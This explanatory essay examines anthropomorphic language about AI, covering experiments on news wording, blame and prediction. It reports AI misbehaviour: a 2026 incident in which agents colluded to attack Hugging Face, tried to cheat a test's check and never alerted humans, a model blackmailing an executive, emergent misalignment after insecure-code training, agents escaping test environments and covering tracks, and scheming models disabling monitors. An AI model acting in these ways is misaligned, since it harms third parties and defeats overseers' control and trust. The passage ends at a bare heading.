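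Neither result shows whether an editor should change a verb. The drivers heard the voice while they were deciding whether to trust the car, and the children had several robots in front of them. Someone who reads that an AI "knows" something sees only one word, often in an article about a product she'll never use. In the experiment by Kambhampati's group, people accepted more answers after seeing the intermediate tokens, but this too concerned what a product displays. The experiment didn't test whether people would have accepted fewer answers if the heading had been "working" instead of "thinking".

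A "thinking" heading inside a product describes the system, and the user sees it when making a decision, so it may have a larger effect than the same word in a newspaper.

### How often do news writers use mental verbs?

Mental verbs can't mislead many news readers if they rarely appear in the news. According to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026), Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of online news from 20 countries for mental verbs used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". They found fewer of these pairings than they had expected. The most common verb was "needs" for "AI" (661 instances) and "knows" for "ChatGPT" (32).

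Many of the 661 instances weren't anthropomorphic either. "AI needs large amounts of data" no more implies a mind than "the car needs gas" does. "AI needs to be trained" expresses an obligation on the people who have to train it. "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to treating the system as a person. Aune concludes that anthropomorphism is a matter of degree, so researchers can't measure it by counting verbs alone.

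The 661 instances in 20 billion words work out to about one in every 30 million, but most news has nothing to do with AI. The share of sentences about AI that contain such a verb would be a more useful figure. A search for "AI" and "ChatGPT" also misses sentences about "the chatbot", "the model" or "Claude", as well as nouns such as "hallucination", which may suggest to a reader that the software perceives things.

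In 2024, Myra Cheng and colleagues published AnthroScore, which measures anthropomorphism without relying on a list of verbs. It hides the name of a system in a sentence and uses a language model to calculate how much better "he" or "she" would fit the gap than "it". By this measure, research papers became steadily more anthropomorphic over 15 years, and papers about language models were the most anthropomorphic. News headlines scored higher than the papers they were based on.

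The two findings are compatible. Headlines can be more anthropomorphic than research papers even if "AI knows" is rare in both, because many other words can make AI sound like a person. Mental verbs may also be much more common in conversation. Mackiewicz says earlier research found that anthropomorphism is common in everyday speech, and she and her colleagues think advice from the Associated Press may have reduced it in news.

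### The same articles with and without the mental words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested how these words affect readers. They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Four groups read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. For each topic, one group read an anthropomorphic version and the other read a plain one.

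The researchers kept the content of the two versions as similar as they could. In the anthropomorphic version, they wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the plain version, that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". They also changed who performed the actions, so recommendation systems that "make predictions" in the anthropomorphic version became systems that "companies use to make predictions" in the plain one.

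Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven out of nine comprehension questions right. They then calculated the effect of the wording on 13 outcomes:

effect = (average change after the anthropomorphic version) − (average change after the plain version).

For example, participants rated on a five-point scale how far testing can make AI safe. Among those who read about language models, confidence in testing rose by 0.18 points after the anthropomorphic version and by 0.27 after the plain one, so the anthropomorphic wording reduced the rise by 0.09 points.

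A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a small real effect. Hou and colleagues compared the two possibilities using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. One hypothesis was that the wording had no effect. Under the other, possible effects followed a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the answer scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. The answers about safety testing were 3.08 times as probable under the hypothesis of no effect as under the alternative.

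By convention, a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive, one above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong evidence. It isn't the probability that a hypothesis is true, which also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with:

odds after the data = Bayes factor × odds before the data.

Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before seeing a Bayes factor of 8.21 for no effect should now put the probability of no effect at 8.21/9.21, or 89 per cent. Someone who had thought an effect four times as likely as no effect should now put it at 67 per cent.

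The table shows the Bayes factors for all 13 outcomes. A number above 1 favours no effect.

| Outcome | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 |
| Developer's or deployer's responsibility | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| The AI system's own responsibility | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
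| AI will equal doctors in 10–20 years | 2.05 | 2.19 | 4.93 |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | 6.72 | 3.09 | 6.19 |
| AI will equal teachers in 10–20 years | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |
| Would prefer AI to teachers | 3.68 | 5.99 | 5.87 |
| AI will replace human experts | 4.35 | 2.87 | 4.90 |
| AI can substitute for human contact | 2.44 | 3.63 | 3.82 |
| Average of the previous six | 3.28 | 8.76 | 9.17 |
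| Testing can make AI safe | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| AI's overall effect on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |

With both subjects together, 12 outcomes favoured no effect, and the question about teachers was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven outcomes favoured no effect and six were inconclusive. Only the answers about teachers were more probable if the wording had an effect, and they were 1.6 times as probable, which is very weak evidence of an effect.

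The strength of the evidence for no effect depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis allows. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the bell curve of possible effect sizes half as wide and 1.5 times as wide. For language models, two outcomes favoured no effect by more than 3 to 1 with the narrow curve, seven with the original and ten with the wide one. They call the results generally consistent, and the direction hardly changes. But the experiment is much stronger evidence against effects of half a point on a five-point scale than against effects of a tenth of a point.

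### Readers who changed their minds

To check whether half an hour of reading could change people's opinion of AI, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people three texts about its dangers. These readers' average view of AI's effect on society became less favourable by 0.40 points on the five-point scale (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor of 36.87). The evidence favoured no change on three other outcomes and was inconclusive on the remaining eight.

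These results compare one group with itself, and for some outcomes the researchers asked different questions before and after. The other four groups answered the same two sets of questions and became more confident in safety testing, which makes the fifth group's result on that outcome more impressive. The change in questions also casts doubt on one of the inconclusive results. Agreement that humans may lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points in the fifth group, even though it had read three texts about danger. But the researchers first asked whether AI can influence people's opinions, and later whether humans might become unable to turn it off, which is harder to agree with. Agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points in the other groups, so the texts about danger probably did make people more worried than they would otherwise have been.

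Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may be more sensitive to a text's claims about AI than to its anthropomorphic language. That is plausible, but the fifth group's results don't establish it, because the researchers didn't edit the language of the texts about danger. One text described how the model Claude had threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The same facts might have alarmed people just as much in plain wording, but someone would have to test a plain version to find out. The shift of 0.40 points also doesn't show that the experiment could have detected a much smaller one.

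The researchers also tested whether people pick up the vocabulary they read. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and GPT-5.4 counted the anthropomorphic phrases. For language models, there was strong evidence that the version people had read made no difference, with a Bayes factor of about 18. For recommendation systems, the result was inconclusive. People who had read about AI's dangers used more of these phrases after reading than before, with a Bayes factor of 2,671, but the second picture showed a different conversation, which may have prompted more of them.

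### Trust in fictional products

Inie and colleagues had already found no general effect of anthropomorphic descriptions on trust. They invented 16 products, such as a legal adviser and a language tutor, and paired them by kind. For each pair, 954 participants saw one product described in anthropomorphic language and the other in plain language, assigned at random. Participants then said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give users better results, or both.

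When asked about their own use, people chose the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51 per cent to 49. If the choices were independent, chance could account for about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with a very small preference but not a large one. Emily Bender, who devised the octopus argument, and her co-authors argue against anthropomorphic descriptions in the paper, so they are very unlikely to have hoped for this result.

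People did have a preference for some products. In the first of two rounds, they favoured anthropomorphic descriptions, with words such as "know" and "believe", for recommendation systems and personal assistants, but plain descriptions for surveillance drones. The second round paired the products with different kinds of anthropomorphic language. People had chosen descriptions that presented the software as a thinker 56.5 per cent of the time in the first round, but they chose them only 49.8 per cent of the time in the second, when the products were tutors and shopping assistants. The earlier preference evidently had more to do with the products than with the mental verbs. With so many comparisons, a few results like these could also be due to chance.

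The participants' explanations suggest why the wording mattered so little. Many disliked both products and chose the one that could do less damage. One person wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people." That is a sensible reason, and changing the verb would not affect it much. But such large differences between the products could also have hidden a small effect of the wording. An experiment in which everyone evaluated the same product would be able to detect a smaller effect.

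### Who gets the credit and the blame

Grammar can affect blame even when no machine is involved. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read about a Mrs Smith reaching for a napkin in a restaurant. Some read that she "toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and wanted her to pay more. A headline that makes the AI the subject of the verb might similarly draw attention away from the company.

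Epstein and colleagues studied this question after Christie's sold a portrait made with machine learning for $432,500 in 2018. A Paris collective called Obvious had chosen, printed and sold the picture, apparently using lightly modified code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer who received nothing. The auction house and the press nevertheless said that an AI had created it.

In one experiment, Epstein and colleagues told some people about an AI that an artist used as a tool, and others about an AI that acted as an artist itself. Those who read about the AI artist assigned less responsibility to the human artist and more to both the AI and the technologist who had written the learning algorithm. The results were similar when people divided an award or a fine among the humans. So treating the AI as an agent shifted responsibility among the people involved rather than simply excusing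 them, and it might even have helped a technologist like Barrat.

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two stories differed in more than their wording. In one, the software acted independently, and in the other, the artist manipulated it. If the software did more and the artist less, it is reasonable to give the artist less credit. To isolate the effect of the words, the researchers would have had to describe the same actions in both versions.

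Petersen and Almor came closer to doing this. They wrote two accounts of a fictional chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital. In one, it "tried to provide" accurate advice and then "made an error". In the other, a company had designed it to provide accurate advice, and it generated a dangerous recommendation. They asked 122 students to rate how responsible each party was, from 1 to 100. The AI's average rating was 49.9 in the first version and 49.1 in the second, and the company's was 72.1 in the first and 69.3 in the second.

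Although these averages were nearly identical, Petersen and Almor report that students who said they had little experience with AI held it more responsible when it was the agent, while more experienced students didn't. This fits Epley's theory that people use human motives to predict a system when they have no better way to do so. Two earlier studies of robots found a similar difference. Factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when they read that "Paul waits patiently" than when they read that UR-5 was in idle mode, but technology students didn't.

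The evidence for this is thin, however. The main result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.032), in a small sample of students who mostly rated their experience very low. The results for the company are more puzzling, because in the statistical model people held it less responsible when the AI was the agent, but the raw average was slightly higher. The effect in the model was also stronger among experienced students, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor had predicted.

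Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence that wording had no effect on how much responsibility participants assigned to developers. But their participants read general articles and then judged separate incidents, which the researchers described in the same way to everyone. In the stories about Mrs Smith and the AI artist, the wording was part of the account of what had happened. A reader of "The system decided to refuse the loan" likewise learns who did what only from the wording. If mental verbs do affect blame, they probably do so much more in reports of particular incidents than in general articles about AI.

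### What a single session can't detect

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, but none was whether people believe a language model thinks, understands or feels. They also didn't ask what a model can do now on a particular task. The closest questions, about doctors and teachers, concern the state of AI in 10 to 20 years. A client who hears that a model "thought about" her contract might still expect it to find contradictions that it would miss. To test that, researchers could give people the same contract and summary, describe the model's work in different words, and record how carefully they check the summary.

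About 89 per cent of the participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment had used a chatbot, and all of them had probably read or heard that AI thinks. The experiment therefore measured the effect of reading a few more pages of such language. It can't show what people would believe if they had never encountered it.

Very small effects would also go undetected. If anthropomorphic wording raised the share of people who trust an AI product from 50 to 51 per cent, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. If 100 million people read the wording, the same effect would lead a million more of them to trust the product.

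Hou and colleagues point out that effects might also build up over months of reading. They could equally fade. Few people now imagine that a computer's memory is like their own, and "thinking" may lose its associations in the same way. To find out, researchers could use a browser extension to replace mental verbs in the news that some volunteers read, and after a year compare their beliefs about AI with those of volunteers who read the original wording.

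Results from the United States may not apply elsewhere, either. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and colleagues in which East Asian participants who believed more strongly in spirits in objects and in nature attributed more thought to robots, while Western participants with such beliefs attributed more emotion to them.

### Do people begin to see themselves as language models?

Capraro proposes that people may also make the comparison in reverse. He calls the biased belief that human thought works like a language model "LLMorphism", from the abbreviation for "large language model". Someone may form this belief after noticing that models write like people. Capraro objects that very different processes can produce similar sentences. Sceptics raise the same objection when someone infers human-like thinking from a model's fluent text.

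He suggests that the belief could spread through analogy, as people extend the similarity from language to the rest of the mind, and through vocabulary, as terms such as "training data", "prompting" and "next-token prediction" become familiar ways of talking about memory and creativity. People have long described the mind in terms of the technology of the day, including hydraulics, machinery and computers. Psychologists already had a word, "mechanomorphism", for attributing machine-like properties to people.

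Capraro accepts some comparisons between people and models, since people do predict, imitate others and recombine what they have learned. He defines the bias as turning these partial similarities into a general account of the mind and ignoring the body, emotions and responsibility to others. By this standard, it is legitimate to point out that people, like models, sometimes give false explanations of their own choices, but it would be LLMorphism to conclude that people have no reasons for anything they do.

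Capraro lists several possible consequences. Employers may find it easier to replace staff whom they see as producers of text. Teachers may accept a fluent answer as proof of understanding. Doctors may pay too much attention to how well patients describe their symptoms, and miss that an articulate patient looks seriously ill. He presents these as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. Ordinary anthropomorphic wording had little effect in the experiments, so there is no reason to assume that describing people in machine terms has more. Researchers could test this by giving managers two accounts of the same employee's work, one in which she "worked out" a solution and one in which she "generated" it, and asking whether software could replace her.

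## Does treating a model like a person help predict what it will do?

An engineer who gives an agent access to a company's servers has to predict what it will do, and so does a lawyer choosing which contracts to hand to a model, while someone reading a news article about an AI usually doesn't. For the engineer and the lawyer, a mental word such as "decided" is useful if it leads to correct expectations. Some researchers have warned for fifty years that such words lead to wrong ones. Others say that people who avoid these words are the ones who get surprised by what a model does. An accident with OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave both sides a case to argue about.

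### Warnings from researchers to researchers

The best-known warning is Drew McDermott's "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), which complains about wishful mnemonics, program labels such as UNDERSTAND. A label like this reminds the programmer what part of the program is supposed to do, but the computer would carry out the same instructions under any name. McDermott advised researchers to rename an UNDERSTAND routine G0034, and then try to persuade somebody that it understood anything. He thought that the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles by a rather limited kind of search, had caused needless excitement because of its name.

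Melanie Mitchell extended the complaint to tests in "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021). Researchers had named one set of language tasks the General Language Understanding Evaluation. A program that beat the human score had outperformed people only on those tasks, but the name made it seem better than people at understanding language. Mitchell also worried about the experts' own shorthand. Someone who keeps saying that a program "thinks" it is winning may begin to expect other things from it that go with thinking.

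In "Thinking Beyond the Anthropomorphic Paradigm Benefits LLM Research" (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng, who also worked on AnthroScore, object more to five assumptions behind the anthropomorphic terms in research papers than to the terms themselves. These include the assumptions that a model has to reason in ordinary language and that researchers should test it with exams written for people. They think such assumptions are often useful but stop researchers from trying alternatives. For instance, a model could carry its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. That might work better, but it would leave no working text for people to read, and the investigators of the July accident depended on reading that text.

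"Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI "scheming" with psychologists' notorious attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A system is scheming if it secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she could have been signing about the water and then about the bird. Herbert Terrace ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, whose longest utterance was sixteen signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Terrace studied the films afterwards and concluded that Nim had largely been responding to his teachers' signs.

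Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on striking anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what would count as language. They see the same three faults in research on scheming. For example, a model told to achieve its goal at all costs might disable a program that monitors it. To learn whether the model tends to scheme, researchers also need to know what it does when the instruction leaves out "at all costs".

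The comparison has limits. Researchers disputed whether Nim produced sentences at all, but whether a model disabled the monitor doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Researchers can also run the same model thousands of times with one phrase changed, which nobody could do with Nim. And they no longer depend on a handful of anecdotes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents acted against their users' intentions. That answers only part of the criticism, because nobody can tell how often agents behave this way without also counting the occasions when they didn't.

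### One answer as evidence for the next

People unfamiliar with these debates also use what they know about other people to predict what a model can do. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan measured this in "Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?" (2024). They showed participants whether one question had been answered correctly, then asked how likely a correct answer to another question now seemed. Across about 19,000 examples covering 79 tasks, participants generalised from one question to the other consistently enough for software to predict their judgements.

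They then compared these expectations with the models' actual performance. When mistakes would have serious consequences, people will use a model only for questions they feel confident it can answer. On those questions, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones. A weak model makes enough obvious mistakes to discourage people from using it, but after a stronger one answers difficult questions, people also trust it with seemingly similar questions that it gets wrong.

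In "Human Learning about AI" (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux looked for a more specific mistake. They suspected that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People in their laboratory experiments did assume this, so they concluded too much when AI failed at a task that humans find easy or succeeded at one that humans find hard.

The inference is sound when it is about a person. Suppose that half of all students are strong and half are weak. Strong students answer 99 per cent of easy questions and 80 per cent of hard ones correctly, and weak students answer 70 and 10 per cent. A teacher who knows nothing else about a student should give her a 45 per cent chance on a hard question. If she then gets an easy question wrong, the probability that she is a strong student becomes

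0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 0.03,

and her chance on a hard question falls to about 12 per cent. But suppose that a model also has a 45 per cent chance on hard questions, and that its mistakes on easy ones have nothing to do with how it does on hard ones. After an easy mistake its chance is still 45 per cent, and a user who reasons like the teacher will stop using it for work it can do.

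Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Some of its unhelpful answers looked less like a person's reply to the question, although they were no less informative than the others. Users who got these answers lost more trust in the AI and used it less. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that making an AI seem human can backfire, because users then judge it even more as they would a person.

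Both studies date from 2024, and newer models make fewer elementary mistakes. Users may have adjusted their expectations too, so the figures for GPT-4 are a poor guide to how wrong people are now. The conditions for the mistake still exist, since Utsho and colleagues found in 2026 that a model's success at one kind of puzzle didn't predict its success at another. Neither study shows that changing the vocabulary would help. People judge a stranger's ability from a few answers without being told that the stranger thinks, and they seem to do the same with a model.

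### Trained on people, and into a character

These studies concern what a model can do. There is a better case for comparing it with a person when predicting what it will tend to do, which Anthropic made in "The Persona Selection Model" (2026). To predict what an angry customer or a careful accountant will write next, a base model has to learn a good deal about how such people behave, so it learns to produce many characters. Further training picks out one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. If this is right, it makes sense for a user to ask what that sort of character would do.

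An experiment from 2025 shows why this might matter to engineers. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying for example that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, it did this about 20 per cent of the time. When the users in the training examples instead asked for insecure code because they needed it for a class, the effect almost disappeared, although the code was the same.

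Both results make sense if training changes the character, because someone who secretly sabotages other people's software probably has other bad intentions, while someone who writes a flawed example for a class doesn't. An engineer who thinks that training only changes how a model writes code has no reason to expect either result. Anthropic compares the difference to that between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. It published this explanation after the experiment, so it didn't predict the result. But anyone about to train a model can ask what sort of person would write the training examples, and doing so here might have given some warning.

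The account doesn't specify how much of a model's behaviour comes from the character. It should also become less reliable as developers train models more with rewards, which reinforce whatever gets the right result, whether or not a person would do it.

The blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating AI systems as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as "stochastic parrots", the critics' phrase for programs that only recombine their training text. He says this requires no claim about consciousness. Hamlet is only words on a page, but it is reasonable to say that he wants justice. People also say that Amazon "wants" something, and that Stockfish, a chess program, is "trying to protect its king", which explains a move much better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers" does. Goedecke points out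 that this approach is Dennett's intentional stance.

The chess example supports less than he needs. As with Dennett's chess computer, the goal and the rules are enough to predict many of Stockfish's moves. But Stockfish plays nothing like a person. It doesn't get tired, lose its nerve or play for revenge, and expecting it to would lead to bad predictions. A system can be predictable from its goals and information without having human habits or feelings. The success of chess programs therefore gives no reason to expect human habits from a language model, though the persona account gives some.

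### One accident, two vocabularies

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Even so, about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages about how to pass the test, often because their own tasks were impossible.

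The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel turned the reports on the accident into a popular story. His *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) describes three "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell over three months, and compares two of the leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the story dangerously misleading. He argued that such language distracts from OpenAI's lax precautions, risks a misunderstanding of why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints most of Seth's reply and agrees with it. Similarly, the columnist Parmy Olson says in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that calling a collection of behaviours a "civilization" invites readers to imagine motives and a society before anyone has shown that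 they exist.

A day before Patel's post appeared, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had objected to Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that agents were "suiciding" for the benefit of the swarm. She wanted safety researchers to drop such loaded language and be more rigorous. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, places her among the critics of human vocabulary and shows that people at the same company disagree about it. Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin both work at Google DeepMind, but Shevlin warned of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He thinks people who see these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are. At OpenAI, Sam Altman insists that the technology is a tool, while a researcher known as Roon thinks a picture of "guys living in computers" will prepare people better for the future.

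Wright's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (2026) quotes an addendum in which Patel defended himself. He wrote that he would have called an alien species a civilization if it had behaved this way, and that the agents' behaviour made no sense without concepts such as intention and motivation. According to The Blaze's *Now they're saying the AIs built 'secret civilizations'* (2026), Roon also defended the term, pointing to the agents' joint research projects and a form of trade between them.

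The agents were certainly organised. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of 30 agent runs that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through other agents. But "civilization" also suggests customs and knowledge that outlive their creators, and the investigators followed this group for less than a week. The agents called themselves a "collective", and OpenAI wrote of an "automated agent collective", as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports. "Collective" covers the same facts, but it wouldn't resolve the dispute, because Patel's critics also object to his verbs, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

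### "The agents naturally assumed"

Seth's list of unacceptable phrases includes Patel's statement that "the agents naturally assumed" there was a check on cheating. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce answers that, according to Wijk and colleagues, would have passed. But they had read a published description of the test, which led them to expect that the scoring program would examine how they got each answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around it.

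An investigator explaining the agents' days of effort has to mention a check that didn't exist. The agents had read a description of the check, and this affected what they did. "Assumed" expresses this in one word, and Wijk and colleagues, whose report is far more sober than Patel's story, use "believed". Seth says that agents don't assume things, because they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". But the word adds very little to what the logs show. It implies that the agents would have acted differently if they had received different information, which researchers could test by giving new agents a description that mentions no check.

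The two vocabularies also lead to different predictions here. Someone who knew only that training rewarded high scores, and that the agents had answers that would score, would have expected them to submit those answers. Considering what the agents had read, and assuming they would act on it, would have led to the prediction that they would hesitate. A critic could reply that earlier training might have produced a general habit of hiding signs of cheating, regardless of what the test description led the agents to expect. That is possible, and the experiment with a different description would show whether it is true.

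Someone can accept that the agents "assumed" something without accepting that they felt anything. Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separate, so he could accept that agents assume things and still deny that they experience time or fear death. He makes his case against the emotional words look weaker than it is by rejecting all of Patel's mental words together.

### "Giddy with excitement"

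Patel writes that agents "became giddy with excitement" when they found the messages. The logs do contain excited text, such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in one agent's working text, and Wijk and colleagues say that such reactions were common. Patel also says that the agent that started the board was "delighted", and quotes a line beginning with "[Excitement]". But the agent may not have written that word, because the line is in curly brackets, which Wijk and colleagues use for their own paraphrases. They paraphrased some text because OpenAI limited how much of the original they could publish.

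"Giddy" adds a feeling to the description, and a line of text is poor evidence for a feeling because models learn such lines from human writing. Olson makes a similar point about an agent that wrote of an "emotional check" and of what its "gut" said. Webb Wright used words like "groupthink" and "altruism" when he reported on the dispute for Gizmodo, and says he never meant to imply consciousness. "Giddy" is harder to use without implying consciousness, because giddiness is mostly a feeling.

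Researchers could have predicted the exclamation marks with either vocabulary, because excited people write like that and so does the training text. To tell the two apart, they would have to look at what the agents did next. Excited people often become careless, so if "giddy" describes more than style, agents that wrote excitedly should have taken more risks afterwards than agents that made the same discovery and wrote about it calmly. Researchers could check this in the roughly 1,300 transcripts. If they found that pattern, it would show that the word helps to predict behavior, though not that the agents felt anything.

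Whoever does this will have to be careful about who reads the transcripts. The investigators had so many that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, including copies of a model that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they weren't confident they would have noticed if that model had lied to them. Hjalmar Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents being studied. People who read the transcripts can be swayed by that reasoning too.

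### "Sacrificed themselves"

Patel claims in an addendum that many agents "knowingly and strategically sacrificed themselves" for shared goals. Some agents did take part in experiments that made them likely to fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information. Mother Jones describes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail.

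In ordinary English, a sacrifice is the loss of something valuable. The immediate loss for these agents was a passing score, but often they had little hope of one, because agents that had seen the answer by the forbidden route thought they would fail anyway and called themselves "poisoned". Wijk and colleagues report that such agents sometimes joined the risky experiments. They gave up little by doing so, like a student who helps her neighbour in an exam when she already expects to be disqualified. Patel is more careful about this in his story than in his addendum. The story says that people were debating whether the agents were truly sacrificing themselves or were doomed anyway.

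The words "suicide" and "death", which also came up in the debate, add further assumptions. When an agent's run ends, the program stops, and the model that produced it can start another run a second later. It isn't clear which part of this, if any, corresponds to a person's death.

Still, the behaviour surprised anyone who expected each agent to care only about its own score. Goedecke lists it first among the social behaviours that a human-like view explains "out of the box". Soldiers, strikers and team-mates accept losses for a group, so a model that has learned from human writing might do so too. A simpler explanation is that, by Patel's account, OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents and to persist with tasks that seem impossible. Anybody who knew that could have predicted that the agents would help one another and go to extremes, without comparing them to soldiers.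 The two explanations could be tested on a model with no training in collaboration. If its agents also take risks for one another, they probably learned it from human text.

### Who saw it coming?

Supporters of human vocabulary say it has already predicted what models do. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that the findings were "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than even he had considered. Goedecke traces the prediction of self-sacrificing agents to "Bayesians vs. Barbarians", a 2009 essay about how a society of perfectly rational people could fight a war against barbarians. If the essay predicted anything about AI, the credit should go to a theory of ideally rational agents, and real people are not ideally rational.

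Goedecke admits in a note that his comparison is partly unfair. The critics he means doubted that AI agents would work at all, and they could have been wrong about the agents' abilities but right that agents aren't like people. Someone could also have predicted trouble without any theory of what agents are like, just as an insurer expects more car accidents, because METR's list of 44 incidents already included agents that broke out of test environments and covered their tracks. Even so, the details surprised people who knew the field well. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

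The human comparison also failed to predict the agents' silence. According to the interpretation of the report in *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, none of the agents informed a human. Among 700 people who knew that they were breaking into another company's computers, somebody would almost certainly have talked. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all would stay silent would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The agents weren't independent in this way. Many were copies of the same model, so if one copy was very unlikely to raise the alarm, the rest were too. The post calls the models' view of their situation "inhumanly narrow", because they acted as if only the verdict of whoever scored the test mattered.

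At least one agent behaved more as a decent person would. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes a paraphrase of the agent's reasoning, in which it called another agent's activity malicious before declining to take part. This refusal counts against Seth's comparison with water, which always runs downhill, though one refusal doesn't make the group's behaviour typical of people.

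With so many things to choose from, either side can pick the events that suit it. Forecasters avoid this by writing down probabilities in advance and scoring them afterwards. In the commonest method, the Brier score, each forecast scores

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that before the test one forecaster had thought of the agents as ambitious colleagues, and another had thought of them as programs that do whatever raises their own score. The probabilities in the table are invented.

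| Event | Happened? | "Colleagues" forecast | Score | "Score-seekers" forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents organise themselves under a coordinator | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Some agents risk their own score for others | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| At least one agent alerts a human | No | 95% | 0.90 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.37 | | 0.40 |

The forecaster who thought of colleagues does much better on the first two events but very badly on the third, so the two forecasters score almost the same overall. Goedecke's list of four social behaviours resembles the first two events, since he chose it after the accident from things that groups of people also do. A company that runs thousands of agents would have most reason to worry about the third event, because it might be relying on one of those agents to raise the alarm.

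A forecaster could do better than both by treating the agents as systems that act on goals and information, and by assuming human habits only where training gives a reason to expect them. She would still need to know about the copies and the rewards, which don't have close parallels in human life. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* takes a more radical approach, setting aside the debate over whether large models are intelligent agents and treating them as ways of organising what people have already written and learned. That may describe what a model is made from well, but it doesn't much help someone predict what 700 agents will do this afternoon.

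### Does agent language excuse the company?

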